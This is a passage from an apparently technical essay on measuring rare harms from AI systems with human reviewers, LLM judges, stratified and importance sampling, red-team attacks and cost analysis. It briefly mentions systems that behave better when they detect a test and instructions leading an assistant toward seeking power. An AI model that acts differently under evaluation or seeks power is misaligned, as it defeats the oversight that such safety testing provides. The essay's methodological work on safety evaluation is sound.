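*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured this by planting errors in correct records of AI agents retrieving test results and ordering medication in a simulated hospital records system. Ghafouri made 416 copies, each with a single error, such as a dose ten times too high or an order for the wrong patient. Six open models then judged the original and altered records separately.

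Given the full record, the judges flagged 84% of the errors on average. They flagged 99% of unit changes, such as from milliequivalents to milligrams, but only 49% of the cases where the agent misreported a value from the patient's record. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that had passed a faulty record as safe. In nine of them, the judge's explanation stated that the reported value contradicted the patient's record.

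The judges that caught more errors did not always raise fewer false alarms. One caught 96% of errors but flagged 14% of correct records, while another caught 71% of errors and flagged 1% of correct records. If 1% of records were faulty, about 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right. At setting A's harm rate, that would fall to about 3%. The study used 193 correct records, which is too few to show that a judge is good enough for rare harms. Even a judge that flagged none of them could have a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%.

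Using several judges helped only a little because they tended to miss the same errors. Combining all six raised the score from 0.81 to about 0.85, on a scale where 1 means flagging every faulty record and no correct one. Medical training did not help. The one medically trained judge missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, which the other five all caught.

What the judges could see mattered much more. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct records and could not tell them from faulty ones. An agent that skips a required blood test may give the same final answer as one that does it. A judge that reads only a chatbot's answer has the same problem when harm depends on something outside the text, such as the user's other medication.

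The errors in Ghafouri's test were deliberate, isolated changes, and real mistakes may be harder to spot. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested a judge on errors that agents made on their own. Across more than 2,000 records of agents at work, the judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that a fixed-rule system had found, although it had the full transcript and the rules' source code. Its output sometimes justified the agent's actions. The judge's measured sensitivity was 56%, but with only 27 violations, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 75%. The judge and tasks also differed from Ghafouri's, so the two results do not show how much harder natural errors are to detect. But if a developer measured a sensitivity of 84% on planted harms and the true figure was 56%, the corrected harm rate would be a third too low.

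A judge's error rates also depend on its instructions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the examples in the judge's prompt. When most of the examples were acceptable answers, the judge accepted far too many answers, which raised the measured accuracy on one question-answering benchmark by 26.8 percentage points. An equal tilt towards rejected answers had no such effect. A developer who fills the prompt with typical outputs, nearly all of them harmless, may therefore get a judge that passes too many outputs. The prompt should balance acceptable and rejected examples, and the judge should be recalibrated after any change to the prompt.

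### When two settings share one calibration

To compare A with B, a developer might calibrate the judge once and use the same error rates for both settings, which halves the number of human labels needed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows how this can reverse the result of the comparison. If the judge's error rates differ between the two models, the Rogan–Gladen correction magnifies the resulting bias, most of all when the judge is poor.

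The paper compared two models on biology questions. The first was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge was much worse at marking its answers than the second's, and the uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used shared error rates for both models widened this false gap to 33 points and made it look statistically certain, with a 95% range from 19 to 49 points. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the Rogan–Gladen range then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, which always calibrates each model separately, put the first model ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

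When harm is rare, much smaller differences can reverse the result, as they can with human reviewers. For example, a judge might catch 80% of harm under both settings but wrongly flag 1.00% of B's harmless outputs and 0.95% of A's. A shared calibration would then make A appear to cause about 130 fewer harms per million than B, when A actually causes 500 more.

The paper recommends measuring the judge's error rates on each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that includes zero does not prove that it is safe to use one correction for both models. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals included zero, but the shared correction still put the first model 6 to 9 points behind, depending on the judge. Detecting a difference of 0.05 points in the judge's false-alarm rates on A and B would take about 620,000 human-labelled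 harmless outputs per setting, while people could compare the settings directly with 47,000 judgments each.

The judge may also miss more harm under the looser setting, as people did with the trained models in Wen and colleagues' experiments. A calibration set built from B's outputs would not show this.

The risk is greatest if the judge is the model that supplies the proxy reward, or a closely related model. Setting A selects more strongly for outputs that this model scores highly, including harmful ones that it wrongly rates as good. The developer should therefore use an unrelated judge and, as with human reviewers, separately measure its sensitivity to planted harms from each setting.

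## Can the sample be aimed at the outputs most likely to be harmful?

An automated judge that is too unreliable to replace reviewers can still help choose which outputs they read. In stratified review, a filter gives every output a risk score, and people read a large share of the high-scoring outputs and a small share of the rest. This approach needs far fewer human judgments to measure the harm that the filter recognises, but it does little to rule out harm that the filter misses.

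### Flagged outputs and the rest

Suppose a filter scores a million outputs from setting A and flags the top 1%. The million outputs include 1,000 harmful ones, and 900 of those are among the 10,000 flagged. Reviewers read 2,000 of the flagged outputs and find 180 harmful, or 9%. Since 1% of outputs are flagged, this gives an estimate of 900 flagged harmful outputs per million, with a margin of error of about 125. A plain random sample would need about 220,000 judgments to estimate that number as precisely.

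The other 100 harmful outputs are among the 990,000 that the filter did not flag, a rate of about 1 in 10,000. If reviewers read 3,000 of these and find no harm, the upper bound on that rate is 1 in 1,000, so up to 990 of the unflagged outputs could still be harmful. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 unflagged outputs without finding any harm. A better filter would leave fewer harmful outputs unflagged, but reviewers would need just as many clean reviews to establish the same bound.

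Lawyers have the same problem when software ranks documents for a lawsuit and people read only the highest-ranked ones. They call the share of relevant documents among the unread ones "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points. That margin is 200 times as large as a limit of 1 in 10,000.

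Comparing A with B takes far fewer judgments when people check only the outputs that the filter flags. If the filter flags 1% of each setting's outputs and catches 90% of the harm in both, 9% of A's flagged outputs are harmful and 4.5% of B's. Separating those rates takes about 480 judgments per setting, compared with 47,000 for random samples. However, this compares only the harms that the filter catches. If it catches a smaller share of A's harm than of B's, the comparison is biased in the same way as when an automated judge has different error rates on the two settings.

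To cover all the harm, the developer has to divide the judgments between flagged and unflagged outputs. The most precise division, called Neyman allocation, gives each group a number of reviews in proportion to

group's share of all outputs × standard deviation of the labels in the group

For a group with harm rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.29 for A's flagged outputs and 0.01 for the rest. The flagged 1% should therefore get about 22% of the judgments. With that split, the formula gives about 7,800 judgments per setting for the comparison. However, reviewers would read only about 6,000 of A's unflagged outputs and would probably find no harm in them. A single harmful output there would add about 160 harms per million to the estimate. The formula assumes many harms in each group, so 7,800 is too low.

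This division also depends on knowing roughly how common harm is in each group, and filters can be overconfident. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on existing human labels in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. For 19 question-answering systems, they used automatic scores to decide how many labels to collect in each of ten score groups. The mean squared error ranged from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher than when every group was sampled at the same rate. In the worst case, the rule cut the top group from 25 labels to five because the scores implied that nearly all its answers were supported by their sources, but people had found that only 77% were.

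Liu and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the same sampling rate in every group. This is sensible for common outcomes, and on three sets of human preferences, sampling without score groups gave 7% to 62% more error. But for setting A, equal rates would improve precision only as much as a 9% larger sample, because only 1% of the reviews would go to flagged outputs. When harm is rare, most of the gain in precision comes from unequal sampling, so the developer has to rely more on the filter.

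Pinterest samples risky content more heavily in its daily estimates of how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which picks each item with a probability based on its views and risk score. A small minimum score gives every item some chance of selection. The system then weights each sampled item by one divided by its probability of selection, so that over-sampling risky content doesn't inflate the estimate. With the same labelling budget, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

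Leaning harder on the score eventually backfires. In a simulation with 10,000 draws, Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to different powers before using it. Compared with ignoring the score, a power of 1 made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. A power of 4 made it 2.9 times as wide as a power of 1, because a few low-scoring items with enormous weights dominated the estimate. A common measure of this problem is

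effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

which equals the number of outputs when all weights are equal. At a power of 4, it was about 1% of the actual sample.

### One sample for two quantilizers

For two quantilizers, the developer can divide the outputs by proxy reward, which leaves no unflagged remainder. A draws from the top 5% of the base policy's options and B from the top 10%. Half of B's draws are therefore outputs that A could have drawn, with the same relative probabilities, so a sample from B already contains a sample from A.

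Call the harm rate in the top 5% h₁ and the harm rate in the next 5% h₂. Then

A's harm rate = h₁

B's harm rate = (h₁ + h₂) / 2

A's rate minus B's rate = (h₁ − h₂) / 2

B is safer than A exactly when the next 5% is safer than the top 5%. The developer can draw outputs from B, sort them by slice and compare the two slices:

n per slice ≈ 7.85 × (h₁ + h₂) / (h₁ − h₂)²

In the running example, all the harm is in the top slice, so h₁ is 1 in 1,000 and h₂ is zero. This takes about 7,850 judgments per slice, or 15,700 in all, instead of 94,000. Reviewers would find about eight harmful outputs on average. Six are enough for significance, and the chance of finding at least six is about 80%.

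The saving is sixfold for two reasons. The difference between the slices is twice the difference between the settings, which cuts the number of checks needed by a factor of four. The two slices together also contain less harm than two separate samples, which cuts the number by a further factor of 1.5. For other rankings of the harm, the saving is between twofold and sixfold.

| Harm per million in the top 5% | Harm per million in the next 5% | Harm rates of A and B, per million | Total judgments, separate samples | Total judgments, comparing slices |
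|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 and 500 | 94,000 | 15,700 |
| 600 | 200 | 600 and 400 | 392,000 | 79,000 |
| 300 | 500 | 300 and 400 | 1,100,000 | 314,000 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 and 500 | 31,000 | 15,700 |

The same sample can certify both settings. If 5,990 outputs are drawn from B and none are harmful, about 2,995 of them are also draws from A, so the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is about 1 in 1,000 for A and 1 in 2,000 for B.

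The method requires exact sampling, and both settings must use the same base policy, proxy reward and mix of requests. The rough version that draws 100 answers and picks one of the best ten qualifies if the developer records the rank of the answer it picks, because the rough version of A picks from ranks one to five. A model trained to imitate the top 5% does not qualify, because it may produce answers that neither quantilizer would. The method is also harder to apply to conversations. If each setting picks five messages in a row, only 1 in 32 of B's conversations consists entirely of messages from the top slice. The saving also shrinks when the settings are far apart. If B had q = 0.5 instead of 0.1, only a tenth of its draws would also be draws from A.

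### Weights for KL settings

Two KL coefficients have no such slices, because either system can produce almost any output. But the developer can still reuse B's outputs by weighting each one:

weight = probability under A / probability under B

A's estimated harm rate is the sum of the weights of the harmful outputs divided by the size of the whole sample. For quantilizers, every output in the top slice has a weight of 2 and every output in the next slice has a weight of 0, which is the same as the method above. For language models, the developer can calculate the weights without human judgment from the probabilities each model gives to the words of an answer. If every harmful output were twice as likely under A as under B, the comparison would again take about 15,700 judgments.

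Real weights vary more, and the effective sample size falls quickly as the settings move apart. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve and A is D nats from B, the effective sample size is e^(−2D) times the actual size. That is 82% of the actual size at 0.1 nats and 1.8% at 2 nats. At 2 nats, the developer therefore learns about as much about A from 10,000 of B's outputs as from 180 of A's own.

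Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove more generally, in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, that under fairly broad conditions, estimating an average in this way takes about e^D outputs, and far fewer are not enough. Stiennon and colleagues' three models were 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from their base policy. Reusing the base policy's outputs would therefore take at least about 45 outputs for the first model, 12,000 for the second and 180 million for the third, and rare harms would need more. Even e^D outputs can be too few. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which understates the effect of rare but enormous ones, and that an estimate's mean squared error can be infinite even when the divergence is finite.

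A simple protection is to draw half the sample from each setting and calculate every weight relative to this mixture. No weight can then exceed 2, because the mixture produces each output at least half as often as either setting does. This reduces the saving but keeps the estimate from depending on a single output.

### Making harmful outputs more common

The same weights let a developer study a safe model by sampling from a deliberately unsafe one, a method called importance sampling. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer once in 100 times and the original gives it once in 100,000, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a harm. Reviewers see many harmful answers, and the weights adjust the estimate to match the original model's rate.

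Angell and colleagues build the unsafe version by activation steering. They take the average difference between a model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, and add it to the activations while the model writes. Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but the original model may almost never give those answers. To keep the two versions close, they can blend the versions' probabilities for each next word, or let the original model take over after the first few words. They choose the strength of the steering and the amount of blending with an automatic search on 10% of the requests.

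A test compared the method with 10,000 ordinary answers per request. On harmful requests, 1,000 weighted answers generally gave similar estimates, and 500 were enough for rates of around 1 in 10,000. Overall, the method needed about 5% to 10% as many samples. It also worked for estimating rates of flattery and invented facts, using 20 ordinary but leading questions for each.

The test provides little evidence about the rarest harms. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary answers contained no harm, and even a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce only one harmful answer on average. One of their estimates is 5 in a trillion, which a sample of 10,000 could not confirm. Automated judges labelled all the answers, so the method reproduces any consistent mistakes they make. It also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside reviewers often lack.

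For human review, the saving applies to each request separately, so judging 1,000 answers to each of the 313 harmful requests would take 313,000 judgments. Reviewing only a few requests is not enough, because small changes in wording can have a large effect. Rewording one request raised the estimated rate for Phi-4, an open model, from about 1 in a million to 19%. A developer comparing settings A and B could at least label one set of unsafe answers and weight it twice, once for each setting.

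Importance sampling fails when the unsafe version of a model produces different kinds of harm from the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested estimates based on 1,024 labelled outputs, sampled after making a model's failures more frequent. For some kinds of failure, the sample included few of the failures the original model produces. The importance-sampling estimates were then far too low, or far too high when a single rare failure appeared and received a huge weight. Labelling 1,024 ordinary outputs instead did not solve the problem, because that sample contained no examples of most kinds of failure.

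In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how closely such samples resemble the real failures. They drew 50 million short answers to each of 20 prompts from a small open model, a billion in all. In place of human labels, they used simple text rules to identify seven behaviours, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. This gave them large collections of real examples of each behaviour. They then chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested whether various methods could produce similar answers with less computation.

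No method produced answers close to the model's real ones with little computation. Writing special instructions for the model or steering its activations took little computation, but the answers stayed far from the real ones however much computation was added. In one published example, a steered model that was supposed to swear while explaining a phrase produced mostly nonsense words. Training on real examples eventually worked better, but only after about a million runs of the model, because the examples had to be found first. Methods whose answers were closer to the real ones also gave more accurate importance-sampling estimates.

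These results are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues, who used larger models and mostly studied refusals, a behaviour for which steering is well developed. But they are a good reason to check the method on a common harm, where ordinary sampling can confirm the answer, before trusting it on a rare one. They also matter for reviewers who read steered outputs to learn how a system fails, because those outputs may show failures that users never see.

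### Which error is worse?

How researchers score wrong estimates can change which of these methods looks best. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that common scores based on the logarithm of the estimate break down when the estimate is zero. Methods often produce an estimate of zero when they find no examples of a rare event.

Their score stays finite at zero and has a parameter, α, that sets how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the penalty is about 6.7 for an estimate of 1 in 100,000 but only about 1.4 for an estimate of 1 in 1,000.

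They tested four methods on very small language models, where the event was a particular word coming next. They measured the true rates, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running more than four billion random inputs per distribution, so they needed no human labels. One method tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. Another, which the paper introduces, had less bias but more scattered errors. At α = 1.5, the new method did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. At α = 2, the method that overestimated did better.

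A developer deciding whether to launch may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates. But if the developer is comparing A with B, overestimating both rates by the same factor would not change the ranking, while scattered errors could.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test at all. Their method starts with each request's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A request can have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 even if the one answer that reviewers saw was harmless. The largest of these probabilities grows as a developer tries more requests, and the method extends this trend:

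1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test request, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

Suppose that among 1,000 requests the largest elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000, or 10⁻³, and the tenth largest is 1 in 100,000, or 10⁻⁵. Going from the top 1 in 100 requests to the top 1 in 1,000 therefore multiplies the exponent by 0.6. If each further tenfold step does the same, the largest probability will be about 10^(−1.8), or 1 in 63, among 10,000 requests and about 1 in 12 among 100,000. A developer would then expect at least one of those 100,000 requests to produce the harm quite often, although none of the 1,000 in the test did.

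The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study floods and other extreme events. It holds for many distributions but not all, and a fit to ten points depends heavily on which requests happen to be in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. In a separate test, the method forecast whether instructions would lead an AI assistant to choose actions such as seeking power.

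No person judged the answers in these experiments. Most of them instead used the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence or keyword containing the dangerous information, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller experiment, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each request and searched them for a keyword. If people judged those answers instead, 1,000 requests would take at least 100,000 judgments. The method reduces the number of requests a developer has to test but may not reduce the number of judgments. Angell and colleagues propose importance sampling as a more efficient way to estimate the elicitation probabilities.

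The forecasts are also much too rough to compare A with B. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, while A and B differ by a factor of two. They are more useful as a warning that a harm absent from the test may appear in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make such warnings more reliable by changing the system itself. It trains agents on tasks split into a small test set and a larger simulated deployment, so that results on the test set better predict the worst case in that deployment.

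### When a hard test is informative

Developers can also target harmful outputs by making the requests harder, for example by asking experts to attack the system. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that searching for extreme failures shows how a model can fail, but not how likely it is to fail. Such a search can still help a developer distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one, though according to Kaur this depends on how differently the two would respond to it.

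Suppose an attack succeeds with probability q₁ against an unsafe system and q₀ against an acceptably safe one. If n independent attacks all fail, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 10% of the time against safe ones, a single failed attack cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. A random sample would need about 4,400 clean outputs to cut the odds of setting A's harm rate, relative to setting B's, by the same factor. If the attack's success rates are instead 90% and 85%, even five failed attacks cut the odds only to about an eighth. If the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of system, its failure is no evidence of safety. A high success rate against unsafe systems is therefore not enough to make a test informative.

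The same reasoning applies when people compare two settings on hard requests. If the requests raise A's harm rate to 20% and B's to 10%, about 200 judgments per setting are enough. If they raise the rates to 90% and 85%, about 680 per setting are needed, and if they raise both to 90%, no number of judgments will show a difference. The result applies only to those requests, and the settings may rank differently in ordinary use.

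Kaur's success rates are illustrations. To estimate the real q₁, the developer has to run the attack against a system known to be unsafe, which few laboratories report doing. To estimate q₀, the developer also needs a system known to be acceptably safe. If the attack succeeds in 18 of 20 runs against the unsafe system, q₁ could still be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If the system being checked behaves better when it detects a test, its q₁ would be lower than this estimate, and a failed attack would be weaker evidence of safety.

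A developer can also easily count too many attacks. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one attack. A second independent attack has to start over, with a different expert or a different random starting point and no shared information. If the developer treated the 100 messages as separate trials, one failed attack would look like far stronger evidence of safety than it is.

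## What does the review cost, and when is it worth paying for?

Comparing settings A and B takes 94,000 judgments if reviewers make no mistakes. At three minutes each, that is 4,700 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work for one person. The cost of any review is

cost = judgments × hours per judgment × hourly pay × (1 + overhead)

where the overhead is the share added for training and quality control. At $50 an hour and an overhead of 25%, the comparison costs about $294,000. Each of these inputs can vary widely.

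### How long a judgment takes

Three minutes per check is an assumption, but a reasonable one for short outputs. In *MythTriage* (2025), clinical experts took about three minutes to check a video for eight myths about opioid addiction. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set of about 65,000 comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours". That works out to just under two minutes per comparison if the total was 2,000 hours, or between four and five minutes if it was 5,000.

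Transcripts of AI agents take much longer to review because reviewers have to follow many steps. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), experienced data scientists took about 20 minutes per customer-service transcript and 30 minutes per data-analysis transcript to check errors that automated judges had flagged, even though they didn't have to look for errors the judges had missed. For TRAIL, a collection of agent transcripts with the errors marked, one person spent about 35 minutes on each transcript, and four others then spent 20 minutes each checking it. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 115 minutes per transcript, or about $38 at an assumed $20 an hour.

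Professional documents can take as long to review. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared work by AI models with work by people in 44 occupations, and took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task.

### What reviewers earn

Some research projects pay very little. *MRMR* (2025) paid its annotators a base rate of $7 an hour, and *TRACER* (2026) paid trained annotators 50 yuan, also about $7. Advertised rates are much higher. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates. A job board benefits from showing high rates, and people may earn less than advertised. But Patwardhan and colleagues get a similar figure from official wage data. They estimate that a 109-minute review costs $86, or about $47 an hour, and think this probably understates what reviewers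 with that much experience charge.

Pay varies most for specialists. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists rates for law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour.

Developers who buy labels from a vendor also pay for management. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10. The assumptions used here give about $3.13 per judgment, which is within that range.

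An overhead of 25% is also an assumption, and may be too low. *MRMR* spent ten minutes annotating each question and four validating it, and TRAIL spent more than twice as long on checking as on the original annotation. Stiennon and colleagues paid labellers to complete a training course, kept only those who were fast and accurate enough, and held office hours to answer their questions. They also describe the time researchers spent as significant. Some labels also have to be discarded. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers labels over several weeks and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. A developer who needs 94,000 usable judgments should therefore order more than that.

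### How the total changes

The table assumes $50 an hour for ordinary reviewers, $150 for experts, 25% overhead, and three minutes per judgment except for transcripts. It also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes except where stated.

| Review | Judgments | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify a limit of 1 in 1,000 with a clean sample | 2,995 | 150 | $9,400 |
| Certify the same limit with a plan that passes B about 80% of the time | 19,440 | 970 | $61,000 |
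| Compare A with B | 94,000 | 4,700 | $294,000 |
| Compare A with B, with fallible reviewers and a second check of each flag | 180,000 | 9,000 | $563,000 |
| Compare A with B, with expert reviewers | 94,000 | 4,700 | $881,000 |
| Compare two settings with harm ten times rarer | 940,000 | 47,000 | $2.9 million |
| Compare A with B on hour-long agent transcripts | 94,000 | 94,000 | $5.9 million |
| Hour-long transcripts and expert reviewers | 94,000 | 94,000 | $17.6 million |
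| Hour-long transcripts, expert reviewers and harm ten times rarer | 940,000 | 940,000 | $176 million |

The changes multiply, so the last review would take more than 500 years of full-time work. Reviewing long transcripts is affordable when harm is common. An agent that takes many steps has many chances to cause harm, so its harm rate per transcript may be well above 1 in 1,000. If A caused harm in 1 transcript in 50 and B in 1 in 100, comparing them would take about 4,600 transcripts and cost about $290,000, almost the same cost as comparing them on short outputs.

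Choosing which outputs people review saves far more money than finding cheaper reviewers. Comparing two quantilizers by slices takes 15,700 judgments, or about $49,000. Lambert puts the cost of a label from an AI model at less than one cent, so a filter could score a million short outputs from each setting for less than $20,000. People would then have to judge only about 960 of the flagged outputs, which adds $3,000. This method compares the settings only on the harm that the filter catches.

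### Costs beyond pay

Reviewers tire, so a large review also takes a long time. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) limited annotators to six hours a day of looking for contradictions between reviews of scientific papers. Under that limit, 20 reviewers would need about eight weeks to compare A with B, and the developer may have changed the model by then.

Some harmful outputs can also hurt the reviewers who read them. A wrong dose is unlikely to distress anyone, but graphic violence or encouragement to commit suicide may, especially after many examples. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said their work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Developers should weigh this harm when deciding whether to run the review, and budget for counselling, shorter shifts and the right to skip material.

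The designs that save the most judgments also show reviewers harmful outputs more often. In a random sample from A and B, reviewers would see about one harmful output every 66 hours. If they read only flagged outputs, they would see more than one an hour, although the total would be about the same. Planting thousands of known harms to keep reviewers alert raises the total as well. For graphic material, it may be better to plant only the 250 or so needed to measure sensitivity.

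### How strong the evidence has to be

Suppose a developer is considering a looser setting that causes harm in either 1 output in 1,000, which would be unacceptable, or 1 in 2,000, which would be acceptable. The developer can make two mistakes: releasing a harmful setting, or keeping the tighter one needlessly. The best choice is to loosen only if the expected loss from releasing a harmful setting is no greater than the expected loss from needless caution. Kaur turns this into a threshold for the evidence:

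likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

The loss ratio is the loss from releasing a harmful setting divided by the loss from needless caution. The prior odds are the odds, before the review, that the setting is harmful. A smaller likelihood ratio is stronger evidence that the setting is acceptable.

Suppose the looser setting, if harmful, would cause $50,000 a day in extra harm and the developer would take 30 days to notice, for a total of $1.5 million. Keeping the tighter setting needlessly would cost $150,000 in less useful answers, so the loss ratio is 10. If the developer thinks the looser setting has a 20% chance of being harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The threshold is then 1 / (10 × 0.25), or 0.4, which requires a clean sample of 1,832 outputs. With a loss ratio of 100, the threshold would be 0.04 and the sample about 6,430.

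The loss ratio and prior odds are easy to skew. The developer loses money by being cautious, while users suffer most of the harm, so a loss ratio taken from the developer's accounts will usually be too low. Kaur recommends publishing both values with the result. The developer should also write them down before the review starts, because favourable values can make almost any clean sample look sufficient.

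### Whether the review could change the decision

The developer can use Kaur's threshold to determine how strong the evidence must be, but not whether to buy it. That depends on the value of information, which is how much the developer expects to save by deciding after the review rather than before it. A review that could not change the decision has no value for that decision, however well people do it.

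In the example, the expected cost is $300,000 for loosening without a review (20% of $1.5 million) and $120,000 for keeping the tighter setting (80% of $150,000), so without more evidence the developer should keep the tighter setting. A clean sample of 520 outputs would not change this, because its likelihood ratio of 0.77 is above the threshold of 0.4. The developer would spend about $1,600 on the review and make the same choice whatever the reviewers found.

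The value of a review is also close to zero at 1,832 outputs, because a clean sample of that size leaves the two choices equally good. A review is worth paying for only if it can provide enough evidence to go well past the threshold. The table shows the value of larger samples, assuming reviewers make no mistakes.

| Outputs reviewed | Loosen if reviewers find at most | Expected saving | Cost of review | Net gain |
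|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,832 | 0 harmful | about $0 | $5,700 | −$5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0 harmful | $11,900 | $9,400 | $2,500 |
| 5,000 | 2 harmful | $27,900 | $15,600 | $12,300 |
| 15,000 | 9 harmful | $72,200 | $46,900 | $25,300 |
| 30,000 | 20 harmful | $99,500 | $93,800 | $5,700 |

A sample of roughly 15,000 is the best value. No review here could be worth more than $120,000, the expected cost of keeping the tighter setting, because even perfect information would save only that much. The developer should not pay $294,000 for a full comparison with the tighter setting. If ten times as many people used the system, the losses and savings would be ten times larger but the reviews would cost the same, and much larger samples would be worth paying for.

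Developers who already expect the looser setting to be safe need a review because it could show that they are wrong. If the chance of harm were 5% instead of 20%, the developer would loosen the setting without a review, so a clean sample would not change the decision. Two harmful outputs in a sample of 1,000 would be enough to stop the release.

### What to do when the review is unaffordable

If no affordable review could change the decision, the developer must either keep the tighter setting or loosen it and monitor what happens. With no new evidence the likelihood ratio is 1, so Kaur's rule favours loosening only if the loss ratio times the prior odds is at most 1. In the example the product is 2.5, so the rule favours the tighter setting.

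Monitoring can reverse this by making the mistake less costly. If monitoring detected the extra harm after three days instead of 30, releasing a harmful setting would cost $150,000 rather than $1.5 million. The loss ratio would fall to 1 and the product to 0.25, so the developer should loosen the setting if the monitoring cost less than about $90,000.

Real use also produces evidence much faster than reviewers can. Suppose a developer gives A to 5% of users and B to another 5%, with a million outputs a day in all, and users report one harm in ten. In nine or ten days, the developer would collect the 71 reports needed to tell the settings apart, but A would also have caused about 235 more harms than B. If users reported only one harm in 100, the test would take about three months and cause about 2,350 extra harms. A review can avoid these extra harms because reviewers can judge outputs that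 no user has received.

Keeping the tighter setting makes the most sense when harm is irreversible or hard to notice. Monitoring cannot undo a death or recall dangerous instructions, and people who receive flattering or persuasive bad advice may rate it highly instead of reporting it. A developer can loosen the setting later, when reviews become cheaper or a better filter is available. But caution may also leave some people worse off, for example if it makes a medical assistant's answers less useful. The tighter setting may not even be safer if harmful outputs rank just below the top.

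The value of a review also depends on the type of control. Halving a quantilizer's q can at most double its harm rate, so a developer with a long record at one value of q knows the worst case before loosening it. Halving a KL coefficient has no such limit, so a developer who loosens a KL penalty without a review should do it in small steps, starting with a small share of users.

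## What can no feasible number of spot checks show?

A developer who paid for 94 million judgments instead of 94,000 would still learn nothing about some kinds of harm. The counts so far are valid only if each sampled output adds new evidence, the sample resembles real use, the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and reviewers can recognise harm. If any of these conditions fails, a larger sample may only narrow the margin of error around a wrong estimate.

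### Outputs that fail together

Answers to similar prompts tend to fail together, and Kaur's correction for this can greatly reduce the effective sample size. With families of 25 similar prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective size is about 29% of the nominal size. If a developer writes 120 templates and makes 25 variations of each, the 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones. If the checks find no harmful answers, the upper bound on the harm rate is then about 1 in 290 instead of 1 in 1,000.

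Writing more variations hardly helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of templates divided by the correlation, or 1,200 in this case. Even a million variations on the same 120 templates would leave the bound at about 1 in 400. The developer needs more templates, and about 410 of them with 25 variations each would be enough to certify a limit of 1 in 1,000.

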